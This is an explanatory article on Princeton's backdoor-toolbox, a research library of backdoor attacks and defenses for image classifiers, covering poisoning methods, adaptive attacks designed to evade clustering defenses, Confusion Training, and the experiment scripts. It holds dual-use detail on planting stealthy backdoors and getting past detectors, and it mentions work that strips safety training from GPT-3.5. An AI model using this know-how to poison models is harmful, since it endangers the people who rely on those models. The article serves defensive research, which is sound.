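# backdoor-toolbox: Princeton's open-source library of backdoor attacks and defenses for image classifiers

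## Backdoor attacks and the origin of the toolbox

backdoor-toolbox is a public collection of research code for studying backdoor attacks on image classifiers, the neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. Tinghao Xie, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues at Princeton University wrote it in Python, mostly on top of PyTorch, a common library for building neural networks. A researcher can use it to plant a backdoor in a classifier, usually by altering part of the training data, and then run published defenses to see whether they catch or remove it. Its subject is image classifiers, not language models.

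### What a backdoor attack does

A backdoor attack makes a model misclassify inputs that carry a chosen pattern, called the trigger, while behaving normally on other inputs. The label the attacker wants the model to give triggered inputs is called the target class. *Backdoor Pony* (Mercier, Smolin et al., 2023), a paper on a rival toolkit, gives the example of a backdoored model in a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign with a yellow post-it note on it for a speed limit sign. The post-it note is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class.

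To plant this backdoor, the attacker picks some pictures from the training set, pastes a small yellow square onto each, and changes their labels to "speed limit". Each altered example is called a poison sample. A network trained on the whole set learns to read traffic signs because most of the examples are unaltered. It also learns that a yellow square means "speed limit", because that rule fits every poison sample. Ordinary pictures don't contain the square, so testing the network on them doesn't reveal the backdoor.

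*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), credits an early attack called BadNets with showing that a visible patch on a few relabeled training images can give the attacker near-perfect control while leaving accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged. The survey also distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples, a better-known weakness of neural networks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model err, and it can work on a model that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor is a flaw that the attacker plants in the model beforehand.

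Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, write the attack as two functions that the attacker applies to a chosen subset of the data. Let the clean training set be $\mathcal{D} = \{(x_i, y_i) \mid i = 1, \ldots, n\}$, where $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ is its label, one of $C$ classes. The attacker controls $p$ of these examples, and the set $\mathcal{J}$ holds their indices. A trigger function $\mathcal{T}$ turns an image into a triggered image. A label function $\mathcal{L}$ takes an image and its true label and returns the label that the poison sample will carry. The victim then trains on the pairs $(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{y}_i)$, where

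$$(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{y}_i) = \begin{cases} \big(\mathcal{T}(x_i),\ \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i)\big) & \text{if the attacker controls example } i \ (i \in \mathcal{J}), \\ (x_i, y_i) & \text{if not.} \end{cases}$$

In the traffic sign example, $\mathcal{T}$ pastes the yellow square and $\mathcal{L}$ returns "speed limit" for every input. The poison rate, $p/n$, is the share of the training set made up of poison samples, and it can be very small. The code instructions for *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) use a rate of 0.3% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the attacker alters 150 of them.

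The formula doesn't require the trigger to be a patch. $\mathcal{T}$ can blend a faint picture over the whole image or warp the image too slightly for a person to notice. Abbasi and colleagues also describe triggers that are natural features of a scene, such as a pair of glasses on a face. The label function can vary too. An attack that changes labels is a dirty-label attack, and a person who looks through the data may notice a stop sign labeled "speed limit". A clean-label attack avoids this by setting $\mathcal{L}(x, y) = y$ and poisoning only images that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. Adding the trigger to these images would, by itself, teach the network little about it, since the network could recognize the images from their ordinary content. Clean-label attackers therefore distort that content, for instance with adversarial perturbations, until the trigger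 is easier to learn than the content.

Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *BaDExpert*, define both as probabilities over a test input $x$ with true label $y$, for a model $\mathcal{M}$ and target class $t$:

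$$\text{clean accuracy} = P[\mathcal{M}(x) = y], \qquad \text{ASR} = P[\mathcal{M}(\mathcal{T}(x)) = t \mid y \neq t].$$

The condition $y \neq t$ excludes images that already belong to the target class. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues defines the ASR without this condition, so the two formulas can give different results. For a perfectly accurate classifier with no backdoor, ten equally common classes, and a trigger that does not affect its predictions, the ASR is zero by the formula of Xie and colleagues but 10% by the survey's, because a tenth of the test images really are in the target class. The difference hardly matters for a strong attack, where 90% becomes 91%, but it does matter when checking whether a defense has removed a backdoor completely or only almost.

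An attacker needs a high ASR and a clean accuracy close to that of an unpoisoned model, since a visible drop in accuracy would make the victim suspicious. Xie and colleagues give an ASR above 80% as an example of a working backdoor. A defender wants to lower the ASR without reducing the clean accuracy. Either aim is easy to achieve alone. For example, a model that answers at random has a very low ASR but is useless.

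### Kinds of attacker and stages of defense

How much the attacker controls decides which defenses have a chance, and papers on backdoors differ a good deal on this point.

In a poison-only attack, the attacker can alter only part of the training data. The victim collects the data, perhaps from the web or from paid contributors, and trains a model from scratch. The attacker cannot control the network's design or the training procedure, and has to implant the backdoor through the altered examples alone. The latent separability paper by Qi and colleagues covers only this type of attack.

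Attackers can do much more if they control training, as they might when a company pays an outside service to train its model or runs training code that someone has tampered with. They can change the training objective itself, for example by adding a term that rewards the network for processing poisoned and clean images in similar ways, so that the backdoor leaves fewer traces. Qi and colleagues list several published attacks of this sort but set them aside, because success with that much control is weak evidence of what a poison-only attacker could achieve.

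An attacker can also plant a backdoor without touching the victim's training data, by altering the network's finished weights, the numbers set during training. Many developers start from downloaded models, which an attacker can tamper with. Qi and Xie published an attack of this kind in 2022 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, before the papers that contributed to the toolbox. Qi writes on a personal homepage that the attacker replaces a very narrow slice of the network with a small malicious subnetwork, and that this works on any model of a given architecture, whatever its weights. Abbasi and colleagues report even smaller changes, including an attack called ONEFLIP that changes a single bit.

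An attack's name does not always identify the kind of attacker it assumes, so the number of attacks in a list is an unreliable guide to the range of threats it covers. The well-known Input-Aware Dynamic attack, for example, trains a second network to generate a different trigger for every image. Abbasi and colleagues discuss it under both data poisoning and attacks at the time of use. In the Princeton group's code for the 2023 paper, the user downloads a ready-made trigger generator before running the attack.

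Xie and colleagues divide defenses by whether they act before or after the model is finished. Development-stage defenses work before or during training, when the defender has the suspect dataset and can watch the network learn from it, including the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) on each example. Some of these defenses, called cleansers, use this information to look for poison samples and delete them, and the defender then retrains the model on the remaining data. Others leave the data alone and try to stop the network from learning the backdoor during training. Both approaches mainly address poisoned data.

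Post-development defenses start from a finished model of unknown origin. In the setting of *BaDExpert* the defender does not know the training data, the training procedure or the trigger, or even whether there is a backdoor at all. What the defender does have is a reserved clean set, a small collection of trustworthy examples. Several kinds of defense fit these conditions:

- Trigger reconstruction searches for a pattern that pushes inputs toward one class, then uses that pattern to neutralize the backdoor. Xie and colleagues object that the search has to assume something about the trigger's form, and that it frequently fails when the trigger transforms the whole image.
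- Model repair changes the weights, for instance by further training on the clean examples or by cutting out suspicious units.
- An input detector leaves the model as it is and rejects suspicious inputs while the model is in use.

A post-development defense can in principle face any of the attackers described above, because training on a poisoned dataset also produces a finished model. A dataset cleanser covers fewer attacks, since it cannot find a backdoor that was put straight into the weights. However, the post-development defender has less information because they lack the dataset that contains the poison samples. Repair also may not remove a backdoor from tampered weights. Abbasi and colleagues warn that such backdoors can survive both further training and compression of the model. Xie and colleagues covered both kinds of attack in their main experiments, with nine that take place during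 development and three that take place afterwards.

### How the toolbox grew

The repository is under Xie's GitHub account. A snapshot of Xie's profile from about 2024 describes it as "A compact toolbox for backdoor attacks and defenses." Xie and Qi both earned their undergraduate degrees at Zhejiang University, then became doctoral students of Prateek Mittal at Princeton. Mittal co-authored all three papers whose code or ideas relate to the toolbox.

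At first the group gave each paper its own repository, including the 2022 attack on finished weights and the latent separability paper. The latter appeared as a preprint in May 2022 and then at ICLR 2023, a leading machine learning conference. The paper questions a common belief among defenders that poison and clean samples form separate clusters inside a trained network. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, its repository, *Circumventing-Backdoor-Defenses*, was created on 26 May 2022 and, as of March 2023, had last changed on 28 February 2023.

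The toolbox already existed by then. In a paper they finished revising on 20 March 2023, Mercier and colleagues compare their own software with "Backdoor Toolbox" and count 13 attacks and 10 defenses in it, all for images. One attack is listed only as "Adaptive", presumably the method from the latent separability paper.

In August 2023, the group presented a paper on detecting poison samples at USENIX Security, a computer security conference. The paper proposes a cleanser called Confusion Training. In an appendix on reproducing the results, Qi and colleagues write that they have already incorporated the paper's code into backdoor-toolbox, which will be "constantly maintained in the foreseeable future". The two codebases had probably shared material for some time, since all ten defenses in the March list by Mercier and colleagues are among the eleven that the USENIX code offers for comparison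 with Confusion Training. The March list doesn't include Confusion Training itself, which suggests that the group added it to the toolbox between March and August 2023, though Mercier and colleagues may have overlooked it.

The USENIX code covers CIFAR-10, GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes), ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and Ember, a dataset for telling malicious software from harmless programs. Ember is the only non-image dataset in this history, and it is there to show that the paper's cleanser works outside vision. It needs its own scripts, and the toolbox is still meant for image classifiers.

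The merger did not replace the older repository, and Xie's profile from about 2024 still lists both it and the toolbox. A copy of the older repository's front page shows 88 commits (saved changes) and no published releases. It is the safer starting point for reproducing the paper's figures because the appendix ties the official evaluation to one fixed version of it, whereas the toolbox was meant to keep changing.

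The toolbox replaced the separate repositories with *BaDExpert*, an input detector that the group presented at ICLR 2024. The paper's abstract says the code is in backdoor-toolbox. The group therefore kept its 2023 promise to maintain the toolbox at least until it added this next defense.

There is less evidence that the toolbox was maintained later. Both main authors had begun to work on language models by about 2024. Qi's homepage from that period describes interests that had widened from backdoors and data poisoning to AI alignment, and Xie's profile lists the toolbox alongside a project that strips the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten fine-tuning examples. This does not prove that work on the toolbox stopped, but the published papers document its contents only up to *BaDExpert*. Anyone planning to build on the code would need to check the repository for the license and the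 date of the latest commit.

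## What the toolbox implements and how an experiment runs

An experiment in backdoor-toolbox has five stages, each with its own command-line script. The user sets aside some clean data, poisons the training set, trains a classifier on it, runs a defense, and retrains on whatever data the defense leaves. The commands below come from the 2023 paper's code, which Qi and colleagues merged into the toolbox. Where names or options differ in the current version, its README takes precedence.

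| Stage | Script | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve clean data | `create_clean_set.py` | Dataset, number of examples to reserve | Reserved clean set and a separate test set |
| Poison | `create_poisoned_set.py` | Dataset, attack, poison rate | Poisoned training set |
| Train | `train_on_poisoned_set.py` | Poisoned training set | Backdoored model, with its clean accuracy and ASR after each pass through the data |
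| Defend | `ct_cleanser.py`, `other_cleanser.py` or `other_defense.py` | Poisoned set and, for most defenses, the backdoored model | Cleansed training set with elimination and sacrifice rates, or a defended model |
| Retrain | `train_on_cleansed_set.py` | Cleansed training set | New model, with its clean accuracy and ASR |

The user specifies the dataset, poison type and poison rate at every stage from poisoning onwards. For a patch attack on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 0.3%, the options are `-dataset=cifar10 -poison_type=badnet -poison_rate=0.003`. The output folder's name includes all three values, so experiments with different settings don't overwrite each other.

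### Reserving clean data

The recommended reserve is 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 5,000 examples for ImageNet and Ember. In the 2023 paper, Qi and colleagues draw these at random from the test data, which the attacker never touches. On CIFAR-10 that leaves 8,000 of the 10,000 test images for measuring clean accuracy and ASR.

The reserve represents data that a defender could gather independently, for instance by taking and labeling photographs. This setup probably favors the defender, because the reserved images come from the same collection as the training images, and a defender's own photographs would rarely match the training data so well.

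### Choosing an attack

The 13 attacks that Mercier and colleagues listed in March 2023 fall into six groups by how the trigger works.

| Group | Attacks | How the trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | BadNets, BadNets all-to-all, Trojan | A small pattern covers part of the image |
| Blended image | Blend, Refool | A faint second picture covers the whole image |
| Clean-label | CL, SIG, Sleeper Agent | The attacker alters images but leaves their labels correct |
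| Input-specific | Input-Aware Dynamic, ISSBA, WaNet | The change to the pixels differs from image to image |
| Source-specific | TaCT | The trigger works only on images of a chosen class |
| Adaptive | "Adaptive" | The attacker arranges the poison samples to escape a known type of defense |

The groups overlap a little. For example, SIG lays a faint wave pattern over the whole image, so it could also count as a blending attack.

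Among the patch attacks, BadNets uses a fixed patch and a single target class. Its all-to-all version is meant to make the model classify a triggered image from class $i$ as class $i+1$. Trojan uses a patch computed to excite particular neurons in a network.

Blend mixes a trigger picture $T$ into an image $x$ by the rule $\tilde{x} = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha T$. At the usual opacity of $\alpha = 0.2$, each pixel is four fifths original image and one fifth trigger. Refool makes the added picture look like a reflection in glass.

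Among the input-specific attacks, ISSBA uses a neural network to hide a different faint pattern in each image, and WaNet warps each image slightly, so neither leaves a fixed patch for a defender to find.

TaCT needs two sets of altered images. The attacker adds the trigger to images of a source class and relabels them as the target class, then adds the same trigger to images of some other "cover" classes but keeps their original labels. The network learns to respond to the trigger only when it appears on images of the source class. On CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues use cars (class 1 in the standard numbering) as the source and dogs and horses (classes 5 and 7) as cover.

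Qi and colleagues tried to give each attack the lowest poison rate at which it still worked well, since a real attacker would prefer to alter few images and low rates are harder to defend against. On CIFAR-10, the rate is 0.3%, or 150 images, for most attacks. SIG and ISSBA need 2%, or 1,000 images. WaNet's trigger is hard to see in any one image, but the attack needs a 5% poison rate and also adds the trigger to another 10% of the training set with correct labels, so the attacker alters 7,500 images in all.

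The 2023 paper has no results for Refool or Sleeper Agent, so a user can't check a run of either attack against it. CL needs an extra setup script before its first use.

### Training the backdoored model

`train_on_poisoned_set.py` trains a classifier with no defense. For CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues use ResNet18, a common image network, and train it for 200 passes through the data. With BadNets at 0.3%, the model has an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 93.8%, against 94.1% for a model trained on unpoisoned data.

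`test_model.py` measures the model's clean accuracy and ASR again, and `visualize.py` plots its latent representations in two dimensions, with poison and clean samples marked. The plot is a quick way to check whether the two groups form separate clusters, which some defenses rely on.

### Running a defense

The March 2023 list has ten defenses. Seven are cleansers, which the user runs with `other_cleanser.py`. The other three, Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning and ABL, are meant to produce a model without the backdoor, and the user runs them with `other_defense.py`.

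**Clustering of latent representations.** Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SCAn and SPECTRE all look for poison in the features that the backdoored network computes. Qi and colleagues describe the common procedure in their latent separability paper. If $f(\tilde{x}_i)$ is the latent representation of training image $\tilde{x}_i$, the defense collects, for each class $c$,

$$H^c = \{ f(\tilde{x}_i) \mid \tilde{y}_i = c \}.$$

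The defense then checks whether $H^c$ contains two clusters and, if so, deletes the images in the suspicious one. In a poisoned traffic sign dataset, the "speed limit" class would contain both real speed limit signs and stop signs with a yellow square, and the network may represent the two very differently.

The four methods differ in how they look for the second cluster:

- Activation Clustering splits each class in two with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and deletes any cluster that makes up less than 35% of the class.
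- Spectral Signatures finds the direction along which a class varies most and deletes the images that lie furthest out.
- SCAn uses clean data to estimate how images normally vary within a class, then tests whether two groups explain the class much better than one.
- SPECTRE estimates the spread of the clean data and rescales the representations accordingly, which makes a small group of poison samples stand out more.

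**Tests on individual inputs.** STRIP blends other pictures over an image and checks how much the model's predictions change. A strong trigger keeps producing the target class despite the blending, so unusually steady predictions are suspicious. SentiNet finds the pixels that most influenced a prediction and checks whether a small region controls the result. Both suit triggers that dominate the prediction, and SentiNet also needs the trigger to be localized. Frequency converts each image into spatial frequencies, where many triggers leave artifacts, and labels it as poisoned or clean with a ready-made classifier instead of the backdoored model.

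Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign other images to that class. If one class needs a far smaller pattern than the rest, the defense treats that pattern as the trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

Fine-Pruning removes neurons that stay mostly inactive on clean images, on the theory that the backdoor depends on them, and then trains the model a little further. It did badly in the 2023 paper. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed at 100% while clean accuracy fell from 93.8% to 83.5%. Qi and colleagues attribute the poor results to the low poison rates in their tests.

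**Suppression during training.** Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) assumes that a network fits poison samples faster than clean ones. It isolates the examples that the network learns unusually early, then trains the network to unlearn them. On CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues set it to isolate 0.1% of the training set, or 50 images.

The merged code includes one defense that is not on the March list, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD). NAD trains a copy of the backdoored model on clean examples, then trains the original to match the copy's internal responses. The group's own Confusion Training has a separate script, `ct_cleanser.py`.

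### How many images a cleanser deletes

The sacrifice rates of these cleansers are not all comparable, because some are chosen in advance. In the 2023 paper, Qi and colleagues fix the rate at about 5% for SentiNet and 10% for STRIP, so on CIFAR-10 STRIP discards about 5,000 clean images even if there are only 150 poison samples to find. The researchers also give SentiNet the exact location of the patch when the attack uses one, which no real defender would know.

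Spectral Signatures deletes 1.5 times as many images from each class as there are poison samples in the whole training set, up to half of the class. The user therefore has to supply or guess the number of poison samples. The number of deletions is small when the poison rate is low, but it grows quickly. On CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures deleted 28.6% of the clean images against SIG at a 2% poison rate, and 48.0% against WaNet at 5%. It also deleted 15% of a training set that contained no poison.

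SPECTRE uses the same quota, but only for the classes it ranks as most suspicious, and the number of classes seems to have changed between papers. Against the same BadNets attack at the same poison rate, it removed 0.2% of the clean images in the latent separability paper and 2.0% in the 2023 paper. Deleting 225 images from one class would give the lower figure, and deleting 225 from each of five classes would give the higher one. The 2023 paper states that SPECTRE covers half of the classes.

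The other cleansers have no quota, so their sacrifice rates better reflect the method. Frequency flagged 0.8% of the images in unpoisoned CIFAR-10 but 34.4% in unpoisoned GTSRB, which suggests that its ready-made classifier doesn't transfer well to traffic signs.

These details matter to researchers who take their baselines from the toolbox. *PSBD* (2024), a paper on another detection method, compares its method with the toolbox's versions of Spectral Signatures, STRIP, SPECTRE and SCAn in experiments with a 10% poison rate. At that rate, the quota described above would reach its cap, and Spectral Signatures would delete half of every class.

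### A worked example

For example, in the latent separability paper, Qi and colleagues tested BadNets on CIFAR-10 by poisoning 150 of the 50,000 training images (0.3%). They used ResNet-20, a smaller network than the one in the 2023 paper, and averaged three runs. Before any defense, the model had a clean accuracy of 91.5% and an ASR of 99.9%.

Spectral Signatures removed 98.0% of the poison samples (147 of 150) and 4.2% of the clean images (about 2,094), so about 93% of the images it removed were clean. The total of 2,241 is close to the 2,250 expected from the quota, which is 1.5 × 150 = 225 images from each of ten classes.

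After retraining on the remaining 47,759 or so images, the ASR, the share of triggered test images classified as the target class, fell from about 99.9% to 1.3%. Clean accuracy was 91.4%. Losing about 2,000 clean images hardly affected accuracy because CIFAR-10 has thousands of examples of each class.

The other clustering methods also stopped this attack, with an ASR of 0.8% to 1.1% after retraining. Activation Clustering removed all 150 poison samples, but also 7.1% of the clean images, or about 3,540.

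BadNets is an easy case, but for some other attacks the elimination rate predicts the final result poorly. Spectral Signatures removed 87.8% of the Input-Aware Dynamic poison samples, leaving about 18, yet the retrained model still had an ASR of 72.4%. It removed only 63.5% of the ISSBA poison samples, leaving about 55, and the ASR fell to 1.1%. These figures are averages, so one bad run may explain part of the difference, but a user who skipped retraining would have wrongly concluded that the defense worked better against Input-Aware Dynamic.

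### Time, hardware and software

The instructions that Qi and colleagues published with the code give approximate times on an Nvidia A100, a data center GPU. For one attack on CIFAR-10:

| Step | A100 GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Train the backdoored model | 0.5 |
| Run most cleansers | A matter of minutes |
| Run Confusion Training | 1.5 |
| Run SentiNet | More than 15 |
| Run ABL, Neural Cleanse, NAD or Fine-Pruning | Less than 0.5 |
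| Retrain on the cleansed set | 0.5 |

The BadNets experiment with Spectral Signatures should take a little over an hour. Older hardware also works. On a single RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer card, Qi and colleagues needed 77 minutes for Spectral Signatures and 150 for Confusion Training. These times include training the model that each method inspects, but not the final retraining.

For a full comparison, the appendix by Qi and colleagues estimates 100 compute-hours. This covers the main experiments, with eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, nine on GTSRB, and eleven existing defenses. The estimate looks too low if it includes SentiNet, because twenty runs at 15 hours each would take 300 GPU-hours, unless SentiNet is much faster on GTSRB or the estimate assumes several GPUs working at once. Leaving out SentiNet is the obvious way to save time.

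The stated minimum is a Linux server with two Nvidia GPUs, four CPU cores, 10 GB of memory and 300 GB of disk space. Most of the disk space is for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 and GTSRB experiments need only about 10 GB. In addition to PyTorch, the Frequency defense needs TensorFlow, and the SPECTRE defense needs Julia, a programming language with its own packages. Users who don't want those defenses can skip both installations.

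CIFAR-10 and GTSRB download automatically. ImageNet takes more work:

1. The user downloads the images and a separate file of validation labels, and puts them in a fixed folder structure.
2. `gen_imagenet_256.py` resizes every image to 256 × 256 pixels.
3. The user opens five Python files and replaces a placeholder with the path to the resized images.
4. Separate scripts, `create_poisoned_set_imagenet.py` and `ct_cleanser_imagenet.py`, take the place of the usual ones for poisoning and for Confusion Training.

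The appendix allows 160 compute-hours for the ImageNet experiments, which test Confusion Training against three attacks. The Ember experiments need only 3 compute-hours and 50 GB of disk space, but their poison samples come from another research group's code. Qi and colleagues provide the poisoned Ember data for download and suggest a separate software environment because the Ember package is old and may conflict with newer ones.

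## The attack and defenses its authors developed

The group contributed three methods of its own to the toolbox: an attack that evades the clustering defenses, a cleanser called Confusion Training, and an input detector called BaDExpert. Most of the evidence on them comes from the group's own papers, which test them against the attacks and defenses of 2022 to 2024.

### Hiding poison among clean images

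Clustering defenses such as SPECTRE work only if a network represents poison and clean samples differently. Qi and colleagues give two reasons why it usually does. First, the network must respond strongly to the trigger. A stop sign with a yellow square still looks like a stop sign, so the network can label it "speed limit" only if its response to the square outweighs its response to everything else in the picture. Only poison samples produce that strong response, which sets them apart. Second, the network learns two unrelated tasks. It can fit every poison sample with the rule "yellow square means speed limit", which ignores the sign itself, so training doesn't push it to represent these images like real speed limit signs.

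The attack in the latent separability paper counters both causes. The attacker adds the trigger to images but relabels only some of them as the target class. The rest keep their true labels, so the training set includes stop signs with a yellow square and the label "stop". The simple rule no longer fits the data, and an overwhelming response to the square would cause errors on the correctly labeled images. The network has to combine the trigger with the picture's content, which brings the poison samples closer to the clean ones.

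Correctly labeled images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker trains the network on weakened triggers and uses the full-strength trigger only in the attack itself, when it can overcome what the network learned from those images. The training triggers also vary from image to image, so the poison samples don't gather in one cluster. Qi and colleagues built two versions, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, from the blended and patch triggers described earlier.

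On CIFAR-10, with 150 poison samples per attack, SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison from six earlier attacks, but only 6.9% from Adaptive-Blend and 0.0% from Adaptive-Patch. After retraining, the two adaptive attacks had ASRs of 69.0% and 94.8%, compared with at most 7.7% for the other six. The other three clustering defenses removed no more than 13.3% of the adaptive poison. However, concealment lowered Adaptive-Blend's ASR before any defense to 76.5%, compared with 89.0% for ordinary Blend.

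The adaptive attacks alter more images than the others because they include correctly labeled ones in addition to the 150. This doesn't explain their success, since SPECTRE removed at least 98.7% of the poison samples from each of five earlier attacks when Qi and colleagues gave them 300 each. Using fewer samples isn't enough to hide an ordinary attack either. SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of the poison samples from ordinary Blend when the attack used only 50.

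An ablation, in which the researchers left out one part of Adaptive-Blend at a time, showed that it needs both parts:

| Version of Adaptive-Blend | ASR before defense | Poison removed by SPECTRE | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Without weaker, varied training triggers | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Without correctly labeled triggered images | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |

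Most of the attack's stealth comes from the correctly labeled images, while the weaker triggers preserve most of its effectiveness. Adding more correctly labeled images makes the poison harder to detect but the attack less effective. With 200 or more, SPECTRE detected none of the poison, but with 450, the ASR before defense fell to 56.5%.

The attack also needs to use few poison samples to stay stealthy. At about 1,000, or 2% of the training set, it lost much of its stealth because the trigger had become common enough for the network to learn a strong response to it anyway. Even with 150, Qi and colleagues could partly separate poison from clean samples when they used their knowledge of which were which to fit the best straight boundary between them. The separation was much smaller than for ordinary attacks. Defenders don't know which samples are poison, but the remaining separation means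 a better detector may be possible.

The group's 2023 paper weakens the earlier result for SPECTRE. When Qi and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, SPECTRE removed 90.2% of the Adaptive-Blend poison and 77.8% of the Adaptive-Patch poison. After retraining, the ASR was 3.9% and 1.1%, respectively. They cite the network as a factor. ResNet18 has 11.2 million parameters, compared with 270,000 for the ResNet-20 used in the first paper, and it separates Adaptive-Blend poison from clean samples much more clearly.

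SPECTRE also searched more classes in the second paper, which may matter as much. In the first paper, deleting 225 images at random from the target class would have removed about 4% of the poison. SPECTRE removed 0.0%, which suggests that it was searching the wrong class.

The wider conclusion, that defenders can't rely on separate clusters, is better supported. With ResNet18, Activation Clustering and SCAn still detected none of the adaptive poison on either CIFAR-10 or GTSRB. SPECTRE detected none on GTSRB, but it also completely missed two other attacks there, so that failure isn't specific to the adaptive design.

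Variants of the attack may be in use beyond image classifiers. *IDEA* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, includes among its five test cases an attack family called "Adaptive-Blend", whose name suggests it descends from the Princeton attack. It was the hardest of the five for the paper's detector, which caught 56.9% of the triggered steps at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Simpler distance-based detectors caught 71% to 72%.

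### Confusion Training

Most cleansers train a network on the suspect data normally and then look for traces of poison. Qi and colleagues object that this lets the attacker control those traces, as the adaptive attacks demonstrate. The defender, however, controls the training and can train a network solely to expose poison, even if that network is useless for anything else.

Confusion Training makes the network unable to do its normal task while leaving the backdoor in place. It needs the suspect dataset and the reserved clean set, and it works as follows:

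1. Train a network on the suspect dataset as usual, backdoor included.
2. Draw a random batch of images $\tilde{X}$ with their labels $\tilde{Y}$ from the suspect dataset.
3. Draw a second batch $X'$ from the reserved clean set and give each image a random wrong label. Call these labels $Y^*$.
4. Adjust the network $f$ to reduce its combined loss on the two batches, with much more weight on the second.
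5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, with new wrong labels each time.
6. Flag every image in the suspect dataset whose label the network still predicts.

The combined loss in step 4 is

$$\ell_{\text{ct}} = \frac{\ell\big(f(\tilde{X}), \tilde{Y}\big) + (\lambda - 1)\,\ell\big(f(X'), Y^*\big)}{\lambda},$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss and $\lambda$ sets the balance. If $\lambda$ were 10, for example, the mislabeled batch would count nine times as much as the suspect one.

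In the traffic sign example, the suspect batches teach the network that a red octagon means "stop", while the mislabeled batches teach it that a red octagon means anything except "stop". The second lesson has more weight, so the network can no longer recognize stop signs. But none of the clean images has a yellow square, so nothing contradicts the rule that a yellow square means "speed limit". At the end, the network gets most clean images wrong and still gives the poison samples their false label, so a prediction that matches an image's given label is a sign of poison.

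The wrong labels have to change constantly. Otherwise, the network could memorize both batches, and step 6 would flag the whole dataset. Excluding the true label also helps. With ten classes, a network that guessed at random would match 10% of the clean labels, and training it away from the true labels lowers that figure.

Qi and colleagues also run the procedure in several rounds. After each round they drop a share of the images with the highest loss, which are mostly clean, so poisoned images make up a larger share of the next round's training data. Finally, they use a statistical test to identify the likely target classes and delete flagged images only from those classes. The reserved images don't need human labels, because the network from step 1 is accurate enough to label them.

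#### Results

The main tests cover eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB. In every case, Confusion Training removed at least 94.2% of the poisoned images and at most 3.5% of the clean ones, and the ASR after retraining was below 5%. Each of the eleven existing defenses tested alongside it left an ASR of 20% or more against TaCT or one of the two adaptive attacks on at least one dataset.

The share of adaptive poison that each method removed shows the difference from SPECTRE:

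| Dataset and network | Defense | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | SPECTRE | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | SPECTRE | 90.2% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Confusion Training | 96.2% | 96.0% |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 | SPECTRE | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 | Confusion Training | 98.3% | 94.2% |

On CIFAR-10, Confusion Training has a fairly small advantage over SPECTRE when both use ResNet18. Its similar results on both datasets are a stronger argument for it.

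The abstract of Qi and colleagues' paper mentions 14 attacks and 14 baseline defenses, but the appendix on reproducing the results lists fewer of each. The three extra baselines are in a separate appendix. The extra attacks come from side experiments, including one on the malware dataset Ember, where Confusion Training removed at least 99.8% of the poison.

The method did even better on ImageNet. Against three attacks, it removed at least 99.5% of the poisoned images and only 0.1% of the clean ones. The researchers suggest that a large, difficult dataset is harder to memorize under the disruption. They also used the cleansed data to train a much larger network, a vision transformer, which reached about 80.7% accuracy with an ASR of zero. A defender can therefore clean the data with a small network and then train a larger one on it.

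#### Costs and weak points

On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Confusion Training deleted 2.2% of the images, and accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.2%. STRIP deleted 10.3% but reduced accuracy less. Confusion Training deletes images only from suspected target classes, so most of the loss may have been in a single class.

The defense also works less well with a smaller reserved clean set. With 250 images instead of 2,000, the share of clean images deleted rose to as much as 21.4%, and the share of Adaptive-Patch poison removed fell to 84.3%, though the retrained models still had a clean accuracy above 91%. The choice of network limits the defense more seriously. ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 gave stable results, but VGG16 and DenseNet121 often failed, which Qi and colleagues think is because they are harder to train.

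The method assumes that a network can still learn the trigger after it has lost the normal task. Qi and colleagues tried two attacks meant to challenge this assumption. In one, the target label depended on the image's true class. In the other, the trigger was a rotation of the image, which adds no foreign pattern. Confusion Training removed 86.6% and 83.6% of the poisoned samples, respectively, less than in the main tests but enough to reduce the ASR to 5.7% and 7.2%.

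Confusion Training reportedly fails against the trigger of Narcissus, a clean-label attack. This result comes from the abstract of TellTale, a competing method presented at a security conference in 2025, as reproduced in Security Boulevard's *NDSS 2025 Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data* (2026). According to the abstract, TellTale correctly identifies at least 95.52% of poison samples in all its tests. TellTale's developers have an interest in reporting that a rival method fails, but the result is plausible. The Narcissus trigger consists of features that an ordinary network already associates with the target class, so destroying the normal task probably destroys the response to the trigger as well.

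### BaDExpert

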